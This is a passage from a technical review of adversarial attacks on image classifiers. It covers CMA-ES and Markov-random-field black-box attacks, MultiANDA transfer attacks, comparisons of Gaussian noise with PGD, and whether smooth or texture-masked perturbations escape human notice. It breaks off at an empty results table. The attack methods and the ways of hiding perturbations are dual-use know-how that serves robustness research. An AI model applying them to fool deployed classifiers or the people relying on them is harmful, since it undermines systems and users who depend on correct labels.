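Inception-v3 takes an input of 268,203 pixel values, so the covariance matrix has about 36 billion separate entries, which take up 144 gigabytes at four bytes each. To draw samples, CMA-ES also has to compute the matrix's square root, and the number of operations this takes with the usual methods grows with the cube of the dimension. Learning the entries is even harder than storing them, because a limit of 10,000 queries provides only 10,000 numbers to learn from.

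A diagonal covariance stores one variance per pixel value and treats the pixels as independent, so the memory and computation it needs grow only in proportion to the dimension. However, it can't represent patterns spread over many pixels, and most of the possible gain from the covariance comes from such patterns.

Tiling is the block noise from the earlier comparison, with one value per colour in each square. Meunier and colleagues used 30 or 50 tiles, apparently along each side of the image. With 50 tiles per side and three colours, the search has 7,500 variables and the full covariance matrix has 28 million distinct entries, which a computer can handle. *You Only Query Once* (2021) also runs CMA-ES on a perturbation tile, and says that adapting the covariance helps by avoiding queries in directions that don't affect the result.

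A third approach is to use a low-rank covariance DDᵀ, where the columns of the matrix D are a limited number of directions. The attacker can then sample noise by adding up the columns with random normal weights, without building the full covariance matrix.

### Does the learned covariance help CMA-ES?

Meunier and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05. They used 10,000 images and up to 10,000 queries per image for non-targeted attacks, and 1,000 images and up to 100,000 queries per image for targeted ones. Their search draws τ and uses ε·tanh(τ) as the perturbation, so every candidate stays within the limit. They also ran two earlier attacks for comparison. Bandits estimates the gradient and reuses earlier estimates, while Parsimonious searches for the best combination of +ε and −ε. The table gives the success rate and average number of queries with 50 tiles, except for Parsimonious,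 for which they list no number of tiles.

| Attack | What it adapts besides the centre | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES with Cauchy noise | one step size | 97.3%, 510 | 83.2%, 9,789 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | step size and one variance per variable | 98.7%, 623 | 94.0%, 6,768 |
| Full CMA-ES | step size and full matrix | 99.2%, 630 | 100%, 6,662 |
| Bandits | gradient estimate | 95.1%, 995 | 92.5%, 25,341 |
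| Parsimonious | no distribution | 98.4%, 702 | 100%, 7,184 |

The full matrix had the highest success rate in the non-targeted test and tied for first in the targeted one. It beat the diagonal version by only half a percentage point in non-targeted attacks but by six points in targeted ones. The diagonal version needed fewer queries on a typical image, with a median of 3,797 for a targeted attack against 4,692, but it failed on more of the hard images. Meunier and colleagues attribute the result to the greater precision of the full version, which also takes much longer to run.

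It isn't clear that the learned correlations caused this advantage. Meunier and colleagues kept the standard settings of CMA-ES, in which the learning rate c is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of variables. With 7,500 variables, C is still almost isotropic after a few hundred queries, so the average non-targeted attack can hardly have benefited from learned correlations. The hardest targeted attacks ran long enough to change C more. Running the same algorithm with C held isotropic would have isolated the effect. The comparison with the (1+1)-ES is a poor substitute, because that algorithm also draws from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and keeps only one candidate at a time.

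The smooth tiles clearly matter. In a variant that allows only +ε or −ε in each tile of a 30 × 30 grid, diagonal CMA-ES fooled the classifier on half of the images within 20 queries. CMA-ES normally draws about 30 candidates per round for a problem of this size, so on those images random tiled noise probably fooled the classifier before the search first updated its distribution.

Meunier and colleagues tested this by adding a single random tiled pattern to each image, without any search. They describe the success rate at ε = 0.05 as "quite high", and found that the best number of tiles was the same for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The noise takes only two values, so it isn't Gaussian, but the result suggests that more of the gradient's energy lies in smooth patterns than would if it were spread evenly.

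### A Markov random field describes the gradient

Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, learn one set of correlations for a whole classifier instead of a new covariance for every image. They assume that the gradient g of the loss, rather than the noise added to the image, has the Gaussian distribution N(0, Λ⁻¹), where Λ is the inverse of the covariance matrix.

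In a Gaussian Markov random field, Λ has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and for pairs of nearby pixels. In the simplest version, every diagonal entry is α and every entry for a pair of adjacent pixels is β. Distant pixels can still be correlated through the pixels between them. Sahu and colleagues use three or four such parameters, and estimate them for ImageNet classifiers from only ten images with ten queries each.

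Multiplying by Λ is a convolution, because the same small pattern of numbers repeats across the image, so the fast Fourier transform can invert it. For an image of N by N pixels, this takes on the order of N² log N operations, compared with N⁶ for inverting a general matrix of the same size.

With the values that Sahu and colleagues report for MNIST, the fitted model's gradient is very smooth across the image. The expected gradient at a pixel is 0.24 times the sum of the gradients at its four adjacent pixels, minus a small correction for the diagonal ones. The gradient's variance is 24 times as large along a uniform change in brightness as along a checkerboard pattern.

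From these figures, we can roughly estimate how much such general knowledge could shorten the noise. If the boundary is flat and its direction follows this model, the best zero-mean covariance puts all the noise into uniform brightness changes, and the noise can be about 2.8 times shorter on average than white noise. Knowing the actual gradient for an MNIST image makes the noise 28 times shorter. Sahu and colleagues therefore use the correlations only as a starting point for estimating that gradient.

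The attacker adds m known patterns to the image and records how much each one changes the loss. If X contains the patterns as rows and L the changes in loss, the best estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = (Λ + XᵀX/s²)⁻¹ XᵀL/s²,

where s² is the assumed variance of the measurement error. The attacker then takes a single FGSM step, x + ε sign(ĝ). The patterns are probes, and they aren't random. Sahu and colleagues use the smoothest waves of the Fourier transform, because the model assigns the gradient the most variance in those directions.

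They compared non-targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 72.5%, 453 | 55.7%, 464 | 45.0%, 448 |
| NES with Fourier probes | 84.4%, 395 | 70.5%, 406 | 53.6%, 418 |
| Bandits | 85.8%, 141 | 77.5%, 190 | 68.4%, 204 |
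| Parsimonious | 99.1%, 165 | 97.3%, 179 | 79.9%, 254 |
| Markov random field | 95.2%, 57 | 92.0%, 84 | 75.0%, 170 |

Comparing the first two rows comes closest to isolating the benefit of smooth probes. Replacing white noise with Fourier waves raised NES's success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points. The Markov random field did better still and was the most successful attack for budgets below about 450 queries. With larger budgets, Parsimonious succeeded more often.

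On MNIST, the method fooled LeNet more often than white-box FGSM after about 75 queries. The same method with an identity covariance for the gradient stayed below FGSM, so the learned correlations made a difference here. Sahu and colleagues attribute the estimated gradient's advantage over the exact one to information from other images. Another likely reason is that the method's probes change the image substantially, so they measure how the loss behaves over a distance, while FGSM, which is also a weak baseline, relies on the slope at a single point.

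### MultiANDA learns from the path of gradient ascent

MultiANDA needs no queries to the model it attacks. In the 2024 conference paper *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues compute gradients on a source model that the attacker fully controls, then rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples for one network to fool others. All their reported attacks are non-targeted.

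The basic version, ANDA, learns both a mean and a covariance:

1. At each of T steps, make n randomly shifted copies of the current image and compute the gradient of the source model's loss for each copy.
2. Update δ̄, the average of all gradients so far.
3. Store each new gradient's difference from δ̄ as a column of a matrix D.
4. Move the image by α in the direction sign(δ̄), where α = ε/T.

The estimated covariance, DDᵀ/(nT − 1), has low rank because D has only nT columns. With 25 copies and ten steps, for example, D holds 67 million numbers for Inception-v3, compared with 36 billion for a full matrix. MultiANDA repeats the process from several random starting points near the image and averages the means, which gives a mixture of Gaussians.

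The name comes from the theory that stochastic gradient ascent with a small, constant step size eventually settles into a roughly normal distribution around a local optimum. Fang and colleagues assume that the first ten steps are already close enough to the optimum for this to apply. Their evidence for normality in hundreds of thousands of dimensions is weak: a two-dimensional picture of the gradients for three images, made with t-SNE, a plotting method that doesn't preserve distances or densities.

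This covariance also has a different purpose from the one in CMA-ES. It measures how much the gradients vary between shifted copies and steps, so its variance is largest in the directions where the source model's gradients are least consistent. The mean contains the direction that the gradients have in common.

The main experiments use only the mean, with one adversarial example for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the average success rate on four other undefended networks. BIM is an iterated form of FGSM. VMI-FGSM adds momentum and reduces the variance of the gradients, and FIA attacks the source model's internal features.

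| Source model | BIM | VMI-FGSM | FIA | ANDA | MultiANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 21.5% | 65.3% | 79.6% | 77.1% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 40.4% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 30.1% | 72.7% | 77.7% | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| VGG-19 | 16.5% | 53.6% | 47.9% | 64.1% | 65.9% |

MultiANDA had the best average for three of the four source models and tied with FIA for Inception-v3. With ResNet-50 as the source, 863 of its 1,000 examples fooled all six other undefended networks, compared with 840 for ANDA and 517 for VMI-FGSM. Its lead over VMI-FGSM was larger on some defended networks. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, for instance, it succeeded on 79.7% of images, compared with 47.4% for VMI-FGSM. The examples do not use the covariance, so these gains come from averaging gradients to find a better mean.

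Fang and colleagues used the covariance in a separate test, in which they drew 20 perturbations per image from the learned distribution. They describe the success rates of these attacks as competitive with those of the single example. But each draw starts from the image after T − 1 steps of ordinary gradient ascent, and the random vector determines only the last step. With the usual ten steps, two draws for the same image can differ by at most a fifth of ε in any pixel, so the draws would probably succeed at similar rates even if the covariance were badly wrong. Fang and colleagues could easily have checked this by replacing the covariance with an isotropic one of the same total variance, but they don't describe such a check in their main results.

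Researchers still use ANDA mainly as a baseline for other transfer attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, groups it with the gradient-based attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compares it with a method that uses the previous gradient to sample points near the image, then averages the gradients at those points. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) adds a transposed input to MultiANDA, which changes the image from which the attack computes its gradients. Its results suggest that this raised the success rate against one adversarially trained network from about 49% to 63%.

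## How do Gaussian attacks compare with gradient-based attacks on the same models?

Published results compare NATTACK and MultiANDA with gradient-based attacks on the same networks, but there are no such results for the attacks built on network moments. Neither KAUST paper compares its attacks with PGD or DeepFool, and Alfadly and colleagues mention those two only as attacks that a related defence had resisted. Theory allows a partial comparison, because optimising the mean of the noise is itself a gradient-based attack. Direct comparisons show that unoptimised noise is far weaker than gradient-based attacks.

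### What would a fair comparison hold equal?

A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same trained network and the same few hundred images, all classified correctly when clean, with the same limit on the perturbation. In the targeted attack on MNIST, the mean of the noise can move each pixel by 30 grey levels, or 0.12 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the random part can add about four more levels to a few of the pixels. The test could either clip each draw at 30 levels or give PGD a limit of about 34. The attack that shifts 31 random pixels by up to 550 levels would need to be compared with a gradient-based attack restricted to the same pixels, and both would have to produce valid brightness values.

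The comparison also depends on how success is defined. PGD submits one image, which either fools the network or doesn't. The equivalent Gaussian attack submits one noise sample that the attacker hasn't tested on the network, and its success rate is averaged over many samples. If the attacker may test ten samples and keep the best, PGD should get ten random starting points. Both are white-box attacks, so they have equal access to the model, but they use different amounts of computation.

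If every draw of noise must obey the perturbation limit, random noise cannot succeed more often than an ideal fixed attack on a known, unchanging classifier. Any draw that fools the classifier is also a permitted fixed perturbation, so the ideal attack would succeed on that image too. Randomness can raise the success rate only if the limit applies on average, not to each draw, or if the search for a fixed perturbation misses one that works.

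### Why an optimised mean shift is a gradient-based attack

Suppose the attacker adds noise μ + σu to an image x, where u is a standard normal vector. The average logit of class k is E[g_k(x + μ + σu)], and its gradient with respect to the mean is

∇_μ E[g_k(x + μ + σu)] = E[∇g_k(x + μ + σu)].

The distribution of u doesn't depend on μ, so a small step in μ moves every draw by the same step. The average logit therefore changes by the average of the changes at each draw, which the ordinary gradients give. This argument requires logits that don't jump. The logits of ReLU networks have kinks but no jumps, and a random draw almost never lands exactly on a kink.

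Optimising the mean shift is a gradient-based attack on a network whose logits are the original network's logits averaged over the noise. The attacker doesn't need network moments and can instead make several noisy copies of the current image at each step, run one backward pass on each, average the gradients and take an ordinary PGD step. For a network with one ReLU layer, the average over the noise has a closed form, which the KAUST solver uses.

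The noise-averaged gradient can be more useful than the ordinary one. In the toy network with a single ReLU, the ReLU's input on the clean image is −1, so the unit is off. The gradient of class B's logit is therefore zero, and a plain gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. With a standard deviation of 1, some draws switch the unit on and the averaged gradient is 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the averaged gradient is practically zero. Averaging helps only if the noise is strong enough to switch the unit on, and the KAUST attacks allow a standard deviation of at most 1.4 grey levels per pixel.

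The covariance has a gradient of its own, which depends on curvature instead of slope. For the noise in two different pixels p and q, the extended version of Price's theorem from Alfadly and colleagues gives

∂E[g_k]/∂Σ_pq = E[∂²g_k/∂x_p∂x_q].

The same rule applies to the variance of a single pixel, with a factor of one half. These second derivatives are zero wherever the logits are linear. A ReLU network's logits curve only where units switch on or off, and weak noise rarely reaches those points. In the toy network, a small increase in variance raises B's average logit by 0.12 times that increase when the standard deviation is 1, and by almost nothing when it is 0.05.

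An attacker might optimise the share of successful draws instead of the average logit. If the boundary is flat, the mean still shifts in the same direction, because both gradients point straight at the boundary.

### The cost of moments and the cost of backward passes

PGD with 20 steps takes 20 backward passes. For AlexNet, the network-moments method takes 4,096 to build the matrix A, before the solver changes the noise. An attacker could run about 200 PGD attacks with that many backward passes.

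For a layer of q hidden units, n pixel values and d classes, the two matrices have q(n + d) entries to store, which gives the 620 million mentioned earlier for AlexNet. Alfadly and colleagues give the storage as 2q + n + d numbers, which would be only 160,000, but that formula adds the matrices' dimensions instead of counting their entries.

Once A exists, each new mean shift requires multiplying A by it. For all 150,528 values of a photograph, this takes about 617 million multiplications, roughly as many as AlexNet needs to classify one image. The formula takes much less computation than averaging thousands of noisy copies, but no less than a step of PGD. The KAUST attack on ImageNet avoids most of this work by shifting only about 3,000 values.

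The constrained solver adds to the computation. An interior-point method typically solves a linear system at every step. This is easy for the 785 variables of an MNIST attack, but a full matrix of second derivatives for every value in a photograph would have more than 11 billion distinct entries. PGD enforces a limit on each pixel by clipping, which takes almost no computation.

Sampling the averaged gradient directly would run the same attack with less compute. Ten noisy copies at each of 20 steps take 200 backward passes, about a twentieth of the compute needed to build A. These passes use the real network, so they avoid linearization error. With a variance of at most 2, the ten copies would probably have such similar gradients that one copy per step would be enough, and the attack would then take as much compute as PGD. On LeNet, all of these amounts of compute are small enough to ignore.

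### Random noise against a one-step attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared random noise with a gradient-based attack image by image in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 photographs.

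For each correctly classified image, they calculated the gradient of the loss once and tried 256 step lengths along it. The shortest step that changed the label has length ε. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius ε and repeated the test with the same perturbations scaled up 2, 5 and 10 times. Using uniform draws instead of white Gaussian noise again makes little difference.

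The table gives results for test images. For the first three datasets, each figure is a median over class pairs. The noise columns give the share of attackable images whose label changed in at least one of the 2,000 draws.

| Dataset | Pixel values | One-step attack succeeds | Noise at 2ε | Noise at 5ε | Noise at 10ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
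| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | close to 0 | close to 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | close to 0 | close to 0 | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, noise five times as long as a successful attack typically changed the label of fewer than 5% of images. The figure ranged from 0.1% for the frog and horse pair to 17% for the aeroplane and truck pair. Noise of the same relative length succeeded more often on the other two small datasets, where the highest rates were 32% for one pair of clothing classes and 33% for one pair of traffic signs.

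The comparison favours Gaussian noise, because the noise could be ten times as long as the gradient-based perturbation and was drawn up to 2,000 times per image. A single draw succeeds much less often than the rates in the table. In two CIFAR-10 examples with noise ten times as long as the gradient-based perturbation, 4.15% of draws changed the label of a cat and 0.2% changed the label of an aeroplane. The gradient-based attack tried only one direction and is weak by current standards, so PGD would probably have fooled more images with shorter perturbations.

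The two examples also suggest how much shorter those perturbations could be. Under Ford and colleagues' relation between error rates in noise and boundary distance, a flat boundary would be 0.31ε from the cat and 0.52ε from the aeroplane. If the boundary is flat, the one-step perturbations were two to three times longer than necessary. Such short distances could explain why noise did so well on CIFAR-10 at 10ε, since 2,000 draws would have changed the label of only about one image in 30,000 if every boundary had been at distance ε.

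On Fashion-MNIST, the flat-boundary formula errs in the opposite direction and overestimates the attack's success. If the boundary were flat and at distance ε or closer, at least 0.25% of the draws at 10ε would succeed, so 2,000 draws should succeed at least once on more than 99% of the attackable images. The measured median was 57%. For many images, then, the boundary must bend away from the noise. Strong noise may also push pictures of both classes toward the same label, which would leave one class correctly labelled.

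### Noise and gradients in recent benchmarks

Recent work on probabilistic robustness measures how likely a classifier is to keep the correct label under random perturbations. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 models on seven datasets, with architectures ranging from small convolutional networks to vision transformers. It measured their accuracy under random noise and against PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which also follows gradients but uses a different loss) and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

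The benchmark averages its noise results over correctly classified images only, but its results for gradient-based attacks cover every test image. To make the two comparable, the table divides each accuracy under gradient-based attack by the accuracy on clean images. All three networks are ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Images fooled by 20-step PGD | Images fooled by AutoAttack | Draws fooled by Gaussian noise, size 0.03 | Draws fooled by Gaussian noise, size 0.12 |
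|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 100% | 100% | 3.8% | 69.4% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 1.3% | 50.7% |
| With PGD examples | 83.8% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

With perturbations of size 0.03, the size that the benchmark associates with adversarial training, PGD caused the standard network to misclassify every image it had originally classified correctly. Under uniform noise of the same size, 90% of those images kept their label in at least 99% of draws.

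The results also suggest that the benchmark uses the stated size of its Gaussian noise as the standard deviation and clips each pixel's noise at plus or minus that value. Clipping would reduce the actual standard deviation by about 28%, which would explain why Gaussian noise of size 0.08 did almost exactly as much damage to the standard network as uniform noise of size 0.1. If the benchmark does clip the noise this way, every draw obeys an L-infinity limit, as PGD's perturbations do, and the comparison at 0.03 is quite fair.

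Strong noise can be an effective non-targeted attack without optimisation. At a size of 0.12, it changed the standard network's label in 69% of draws, above the 50% maximum for a single flat boundary. Several wrong classes must therefore surround many of the images, or the boundary must curve around them. With clipping, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 22 grey levels. PGD fools the same network every time while changing no pixel by more than a small fraction of the brightness range.

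Networks can rank differently in robustness to noise than in robustness to gradient-based attacks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trained networks on randomly sampled attacks and gave less weight to the most damaging ones. The table compares three of their ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10. The noise figures can be higher than the clean accuracy, so they must count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

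| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Correct in noise, size 0.1 | Correct in noise, size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With FGSM examples | 87.2% | 0.01% | 88.9% | 59.9% |
| With PGD examples | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| With weighted random attacks | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

The network trained with FGSM examples withstood moderate noise in almost nine of ten draws, but PGD fooled it on nearly every image. The third network tolerated noise best, yet PGD fooled it more often than it fooled the second. A test with random noise therefore can't replace a gradient-based attack, even to decide which of two networks is more robust.

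Neither set of experiments tests a Gaussian with a mean or covariance optimised for the image. They show how weak undirected noise is, but the PGD results are probably the better guide to an optimised mean shift, because optimising the mean follows nearly the same gradient as PGD.

### What does the randomness buy in return?

A Gaussian attack produces a new adversarial image with every draw. This could help an attacker get past a filter that detects repeated images, or provide varied examples for training. The KAUST attacks offer little variety, because their draws for an image are nearly identical.

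The attack of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir is designed to produce a range of examples. It starts from a picture of random brightness values and repeats two operations. The attacker first adds a little white noise, then takes a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss and pulls the picture back toward the original. In theory, this procedure, called Langevin dynamics, produces a perturbation δ with probability proportional to

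exp(c₂f(x + δ) − c₁‖δ‖²),

where f is the loss and the constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between a small perturbation and a high loss.

If the loss is linear near the image, with gradient h, completing the square turns this expression into a normal distribution with mean c₂h/(2c₁) and covariance I/(2c₁), where I is the identity matrix. The attack is then exactly a Gaussian attack with isotropic noise and a mean shifted along the gradient. If the loss also curves, with a matrix H of second derivatives, the covariance becomes (2c₁I − c₂H)⁻¹, as long as the matrix in brackets has only positive eigenvalues. The noise then varies more in directions where the loss curves upward. Langevin dynamics can therefore adapt the covariance to the network without calculating H. These formulas ignore the limits on brightness and assume that the variance of the noise added at each step is twice the step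 size, although the attacker can set the two separately in the algorithm.

There is little evidence that such variety makes a better attack. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir test their networks against PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and random noise, but their main results don't include a success rate for the sampled attacks. A variant of their training gives some indirect evidence, because it uses the sampled attacks without the special weighting. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 32.2% accuracy against PGD, compared with 45.8% for one trained on PGD examples. In strong noise, it classified 79.8% of draws correctly, slightly more than the PGD-trained network's 77.0%. Training on the sampled attacks apparently did less to correct the network's worst weaknesses than training on PGD examples.

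There is stronger evidence for averaging gradients over random changes, which helped ANDA's attacks transfer to other networks. But the attacker used that randomness only to search for a perturbation, then submitted a single fixed one.

Optimising a perturbation under noise adds little protection against later noise, because a fixed perturbation that goes slightly past the decision boundary will usually still fool the model. Suppose the boundary is flat and the later noise has the same length as the distance to the boundary. To fool the model in 99% of draws, the perturbation needs to be only 0.6% longer than that distance for a photograph with 150,528 values, and 8% longer for an MNIST digit. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so noise could restore the correct label in up to half of the draws. PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as its limit allows, which usually moves the image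 further past the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own theory, which predicts that random noise is very unlikely to restore the correct label of an attacked image. They contrast this with earlier experiments in which natural changes in real environments did make adversarial images less effective. An attacker who expects such changes would do better to average gradients over them than over white noise.

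## Does smoothness keep people from noticing the perturbation?

Smoothness alone doesn't reliably hide a perturbation. Smoothing can make noise easier or harder to see, depending on how large the image looks to the viewer, and the attacker usually has to make a bigger change. The best evidence from viewers instead supports putting rough noise in parts of the image that are already rough.

People who call smooth perturbations inconspicuous may be making any of three claims:

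- Smooth noise is harder to see than rough noise of the same norm.
- An attacker can make a smooth perturbation larger before anyone notices it.
- Noise that follows the image's own smooth areas and edges disappears among them.

A perturbation that has to be smooth needs a larger norm to reach the decision boundary, so being less visible at the same norm may not help the attacker. Smoothing helps only if it increases the norm that viewers overlook by more than it increases the norm that the attack needs.

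Most of the evidence comes from deterministic attacks, which add one fixed perturbation instead of random noise. They are relevant because a fixed perturbation corresponds to the mean shift of a Gaussian attack. Alfadly and colleagues smooth this mean with a total-variation penalty and keep the covariance isotropic.

### How the eye responds to fine and coarse patterns

Vision researchers measure contrast sensitivity by showing people stripes and lowering the contrast until the stripes disappear. Sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast a person can see. Sensitivity depends on spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the visual field. People are most sensitive to medium frequencies and less sensitive to finer and coarser stripes.

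The position of the peak varies with brightness and other conditions. A widely used formula that Mannos and Sakrison published in 1974 puts it near 8 cycles per degree:

S(f) = 2.6 (0.0192 + 0.114f) exp(−(0.114f)^1.1),

where f is the spatial frequency and S is the sensitivity relative to a maximum of about 1.

The same pattern of pixels can have different spatial frequencies on different screens. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), 38 people sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at images 15.24 cm wide, which filled 14.2 degrees of their visual field. A photograph 224 pixels wide would have about 16 pixels per degree at that size. Shown 6 cm wide at the same distance, it would have about 40. The table applies the formula to stripes of equal norm at both sizes.

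| Pixels per light-dark cycle | 6 cm wide: cycles per degree | 6 cm wide: sensitivity | 15.24 cm wide: cycles per degree | 15.24 cm wide: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 7.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 32 | 1.25 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

On the smaller picture, people's sensitivity to the finest stripes is only about half its maximum. Doubling the stripes' width shifts them toward the frequencies people see best and nearly doubles sensitivity. On the larger picture, sensitivity to the finest stripes is already at its peak, so doubling their width lowers it by 18%. Stepping back from the screen has the same effect as shrinking the picture. Whether smooth noise is harder to see at equal norm therefore depends on image size and viewing distance.

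The formula describes barely visible stripes on a plain background. When contrast is well above the visibility threshold, coarse and fine stripes of equal contrast look about equally strong. So for a large perturbation, smoothing in either direction matters less than the table suggests.

### SmoothFool and the price of smoothness

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, adapted DeepFool to produce smooth perturbations. Their attack repeats four steps until the label changes:

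1. Use DeepFool to find a nearby image just across the decision boundary.
2. Compute the gradient there, which gives a direction w that points straight at the boundary.
3. Blur w to remove its fine detail, which leaves a smooth direction w̃.
4. Move the image along w̃ until it reaches a flat approximation of the boundary.

If a step produces invalid brightness values, the attack spreads the correction over neighbouring pixels, because clipping each pixel separately would put sharp edges back into the perturbation. The filter is a Gaussian blur, named after its bell-shaped weights, but the attack uses no random noise.

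For a flat boundary at distance m, the smooth perturbation has length

m / cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and w̃. Stronger blurring usually widens this angle, so the perturbation has to grow. Dabouei and colleagues say that their perturbations were only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's, which would correspond to an angle of about 56 degrees.

The ratio varied widely between networks. With a two-pixel blur, it was 1.5 and 1.9 for the two MNIST networks and between 1.1 and 2.3 for the five ImageNet networks, but about 8 for the two CIFAR-10 networks. The figure of 1.8 matches the average over the MNIST and ImageNet networks. Including CIFAR-10 raises the average to 3.2. A two-pixel blur is much stronger relative to a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image than to an ImageNet photograph, which may explain part of the difference.

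SmoothFool's perturbations were smoother than DeepFool's. Dabouei and colleagues measured roughness as the energy left after subtracting a slightly blurred copy of the perturbation. On ImageNet, this fine detail accounted for 66% to 87% of the energy in DeepFool's perturbations but 4% to 5% in SmoothFool's. Although SmoothFool's perturbations were larger overall, they contained roughly 4 to 12 times less fine detail. They would be less visible to viewers who notice only grain, but might not be to those who notice large patches.

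Dabouei and colleagues argue that smooth perturbations can be larger because people notice them less easily. They support this with pictures but did not test it on viewers. The sensitivity formula gives a rough idea of when they could be right. Suppose DeepFool's perturbation is white noise, and SmoothFool's is the same noise after a two-pixel blur, enlarged to 1.8 times DeepFool's length. The smooth version would be about 0.7 times as visible as DeepFool's on the 15.24 cm picture, but about 1.7 times as visible on the 6 cm picture. Treating DeepFool's perturbation as white noise is reasonable because white noise would have 76% of its energy in fine detail by the same measure.

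With zero-mean noise, a smooth covariance can shorten the noise an attacker needs, as in the earlier block-noise example. But even for a 1% flip rate, that noise had to be about 20 times as long as a mean shift made from the same blocks, so smoothing the covariance is a poor way to hide it.

Dabouei and colleagues also increased the blur until it was about as wide as the whole image. This made the perturbation nearly uniform, which amounts to adding one well-chosen constant to each colour channel, and it still fooled the classifier on half of the CIFAR-10 images. People may see the result as a slight tint. They could easily spot it next to the original, but might attribute it to the lighting if they saw only the altered picture.

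Dabouei and colleagues claim a related advantage for smooth perturbations, "plausible deniability". An attacker could pass off a smooth perturbation as a natural effect such as a shadow. People can see it but may have no reason to suspect it.

### Low-frequency attacks at a fixed limit

A low-frequency attack changes only the coarse patterns in an image. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) showed that this is enough to fool classifiers. The attack in *Guessing Smart* (2018) searches with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used to create textures in computer graphics. The paper describes these patterns as looking reasonably "natural", but a natural-looking pattern can still be easy to see on top of a photograph.

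Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that low-frequency perturbations are perceptible when each pixel can change by up to 16 of 255 grey levels, which they take as a reason to doubt the L-infinity norm as a measure of distortion. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) goes further and says that people can easily perceive low-frequency perturbations even when the norm is small.

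The L2 and L-infinity norms don't measure how a perturbation is arranged across the image, which affects how it looks. Suppose an attacker brightens half of the pixels by 16 levels and darkens the other half by 16. Both norms are the same whether the bright pixels are scattered or gathered into patches, but scattered pixels look like grain and patches look like stains. On a typical screen, raising a mid-grey area by 16 levels makes it about 30% brighter, and under good conditions people can detect patterns with less than 1% contrast.

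These findings count against the first claim, that smooth noise is harder to see at equal norm, at least for perturbations of this size. Visibility also depends on the size of the patterns and on the photograph, so the findings don't show that every smooth perturbation is more visible than a rough one.

### Hiding noise in the image's own texture

A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern with similar frequencies and orientation, an effect vision researchers call masking. Grass, gravel and fur can hide noise that would stand out against a clear sky. Masking depends on the image, so the best perturbation may be smooth in one place and rough in another.

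In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) call a perturbation "smooth" if it is smooth in the image's flat areas, even if it is noisy in textured areas and changes sharply across edges. They compare this to digital watermarking, which hides a signal in a picture. Textures and contours can hide a strong watermark, but even a weak one is visible in flat areas.

The method links neighbouring pixels according to how similar they are in the original image. Let z be an unsmoothed perturbation. Apart from a scaling of each pixel, the smooth version r minimises

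(α/2) Σ w_ij ‖r_i − r_j‖² + (1 − α) ‖r − z‖²,

where w_ij is the strength of the link between pixels i and j. The first term pushes strongly linked pixels toward the same change. Pixels on opposite sides of an edge have a weak link, so their changes can differ. The second term keeps r close to z, and a larger α gives a smoother result.

Zhang and colleagues added this filter to two standard attacks. In PGD, they smooth the gradient at each step, and in the Carlini–Wagner attack, the optimiser adjusts z while the classifier receives an image with the smoothed perturbation. The table gives the share of images fooled and the average L2 distortion, on the 0 to 1 brightness scale, for non-targeted attacks.

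| Attack | MNIST network | Inception-v3, ImageNet | ResNetV2-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
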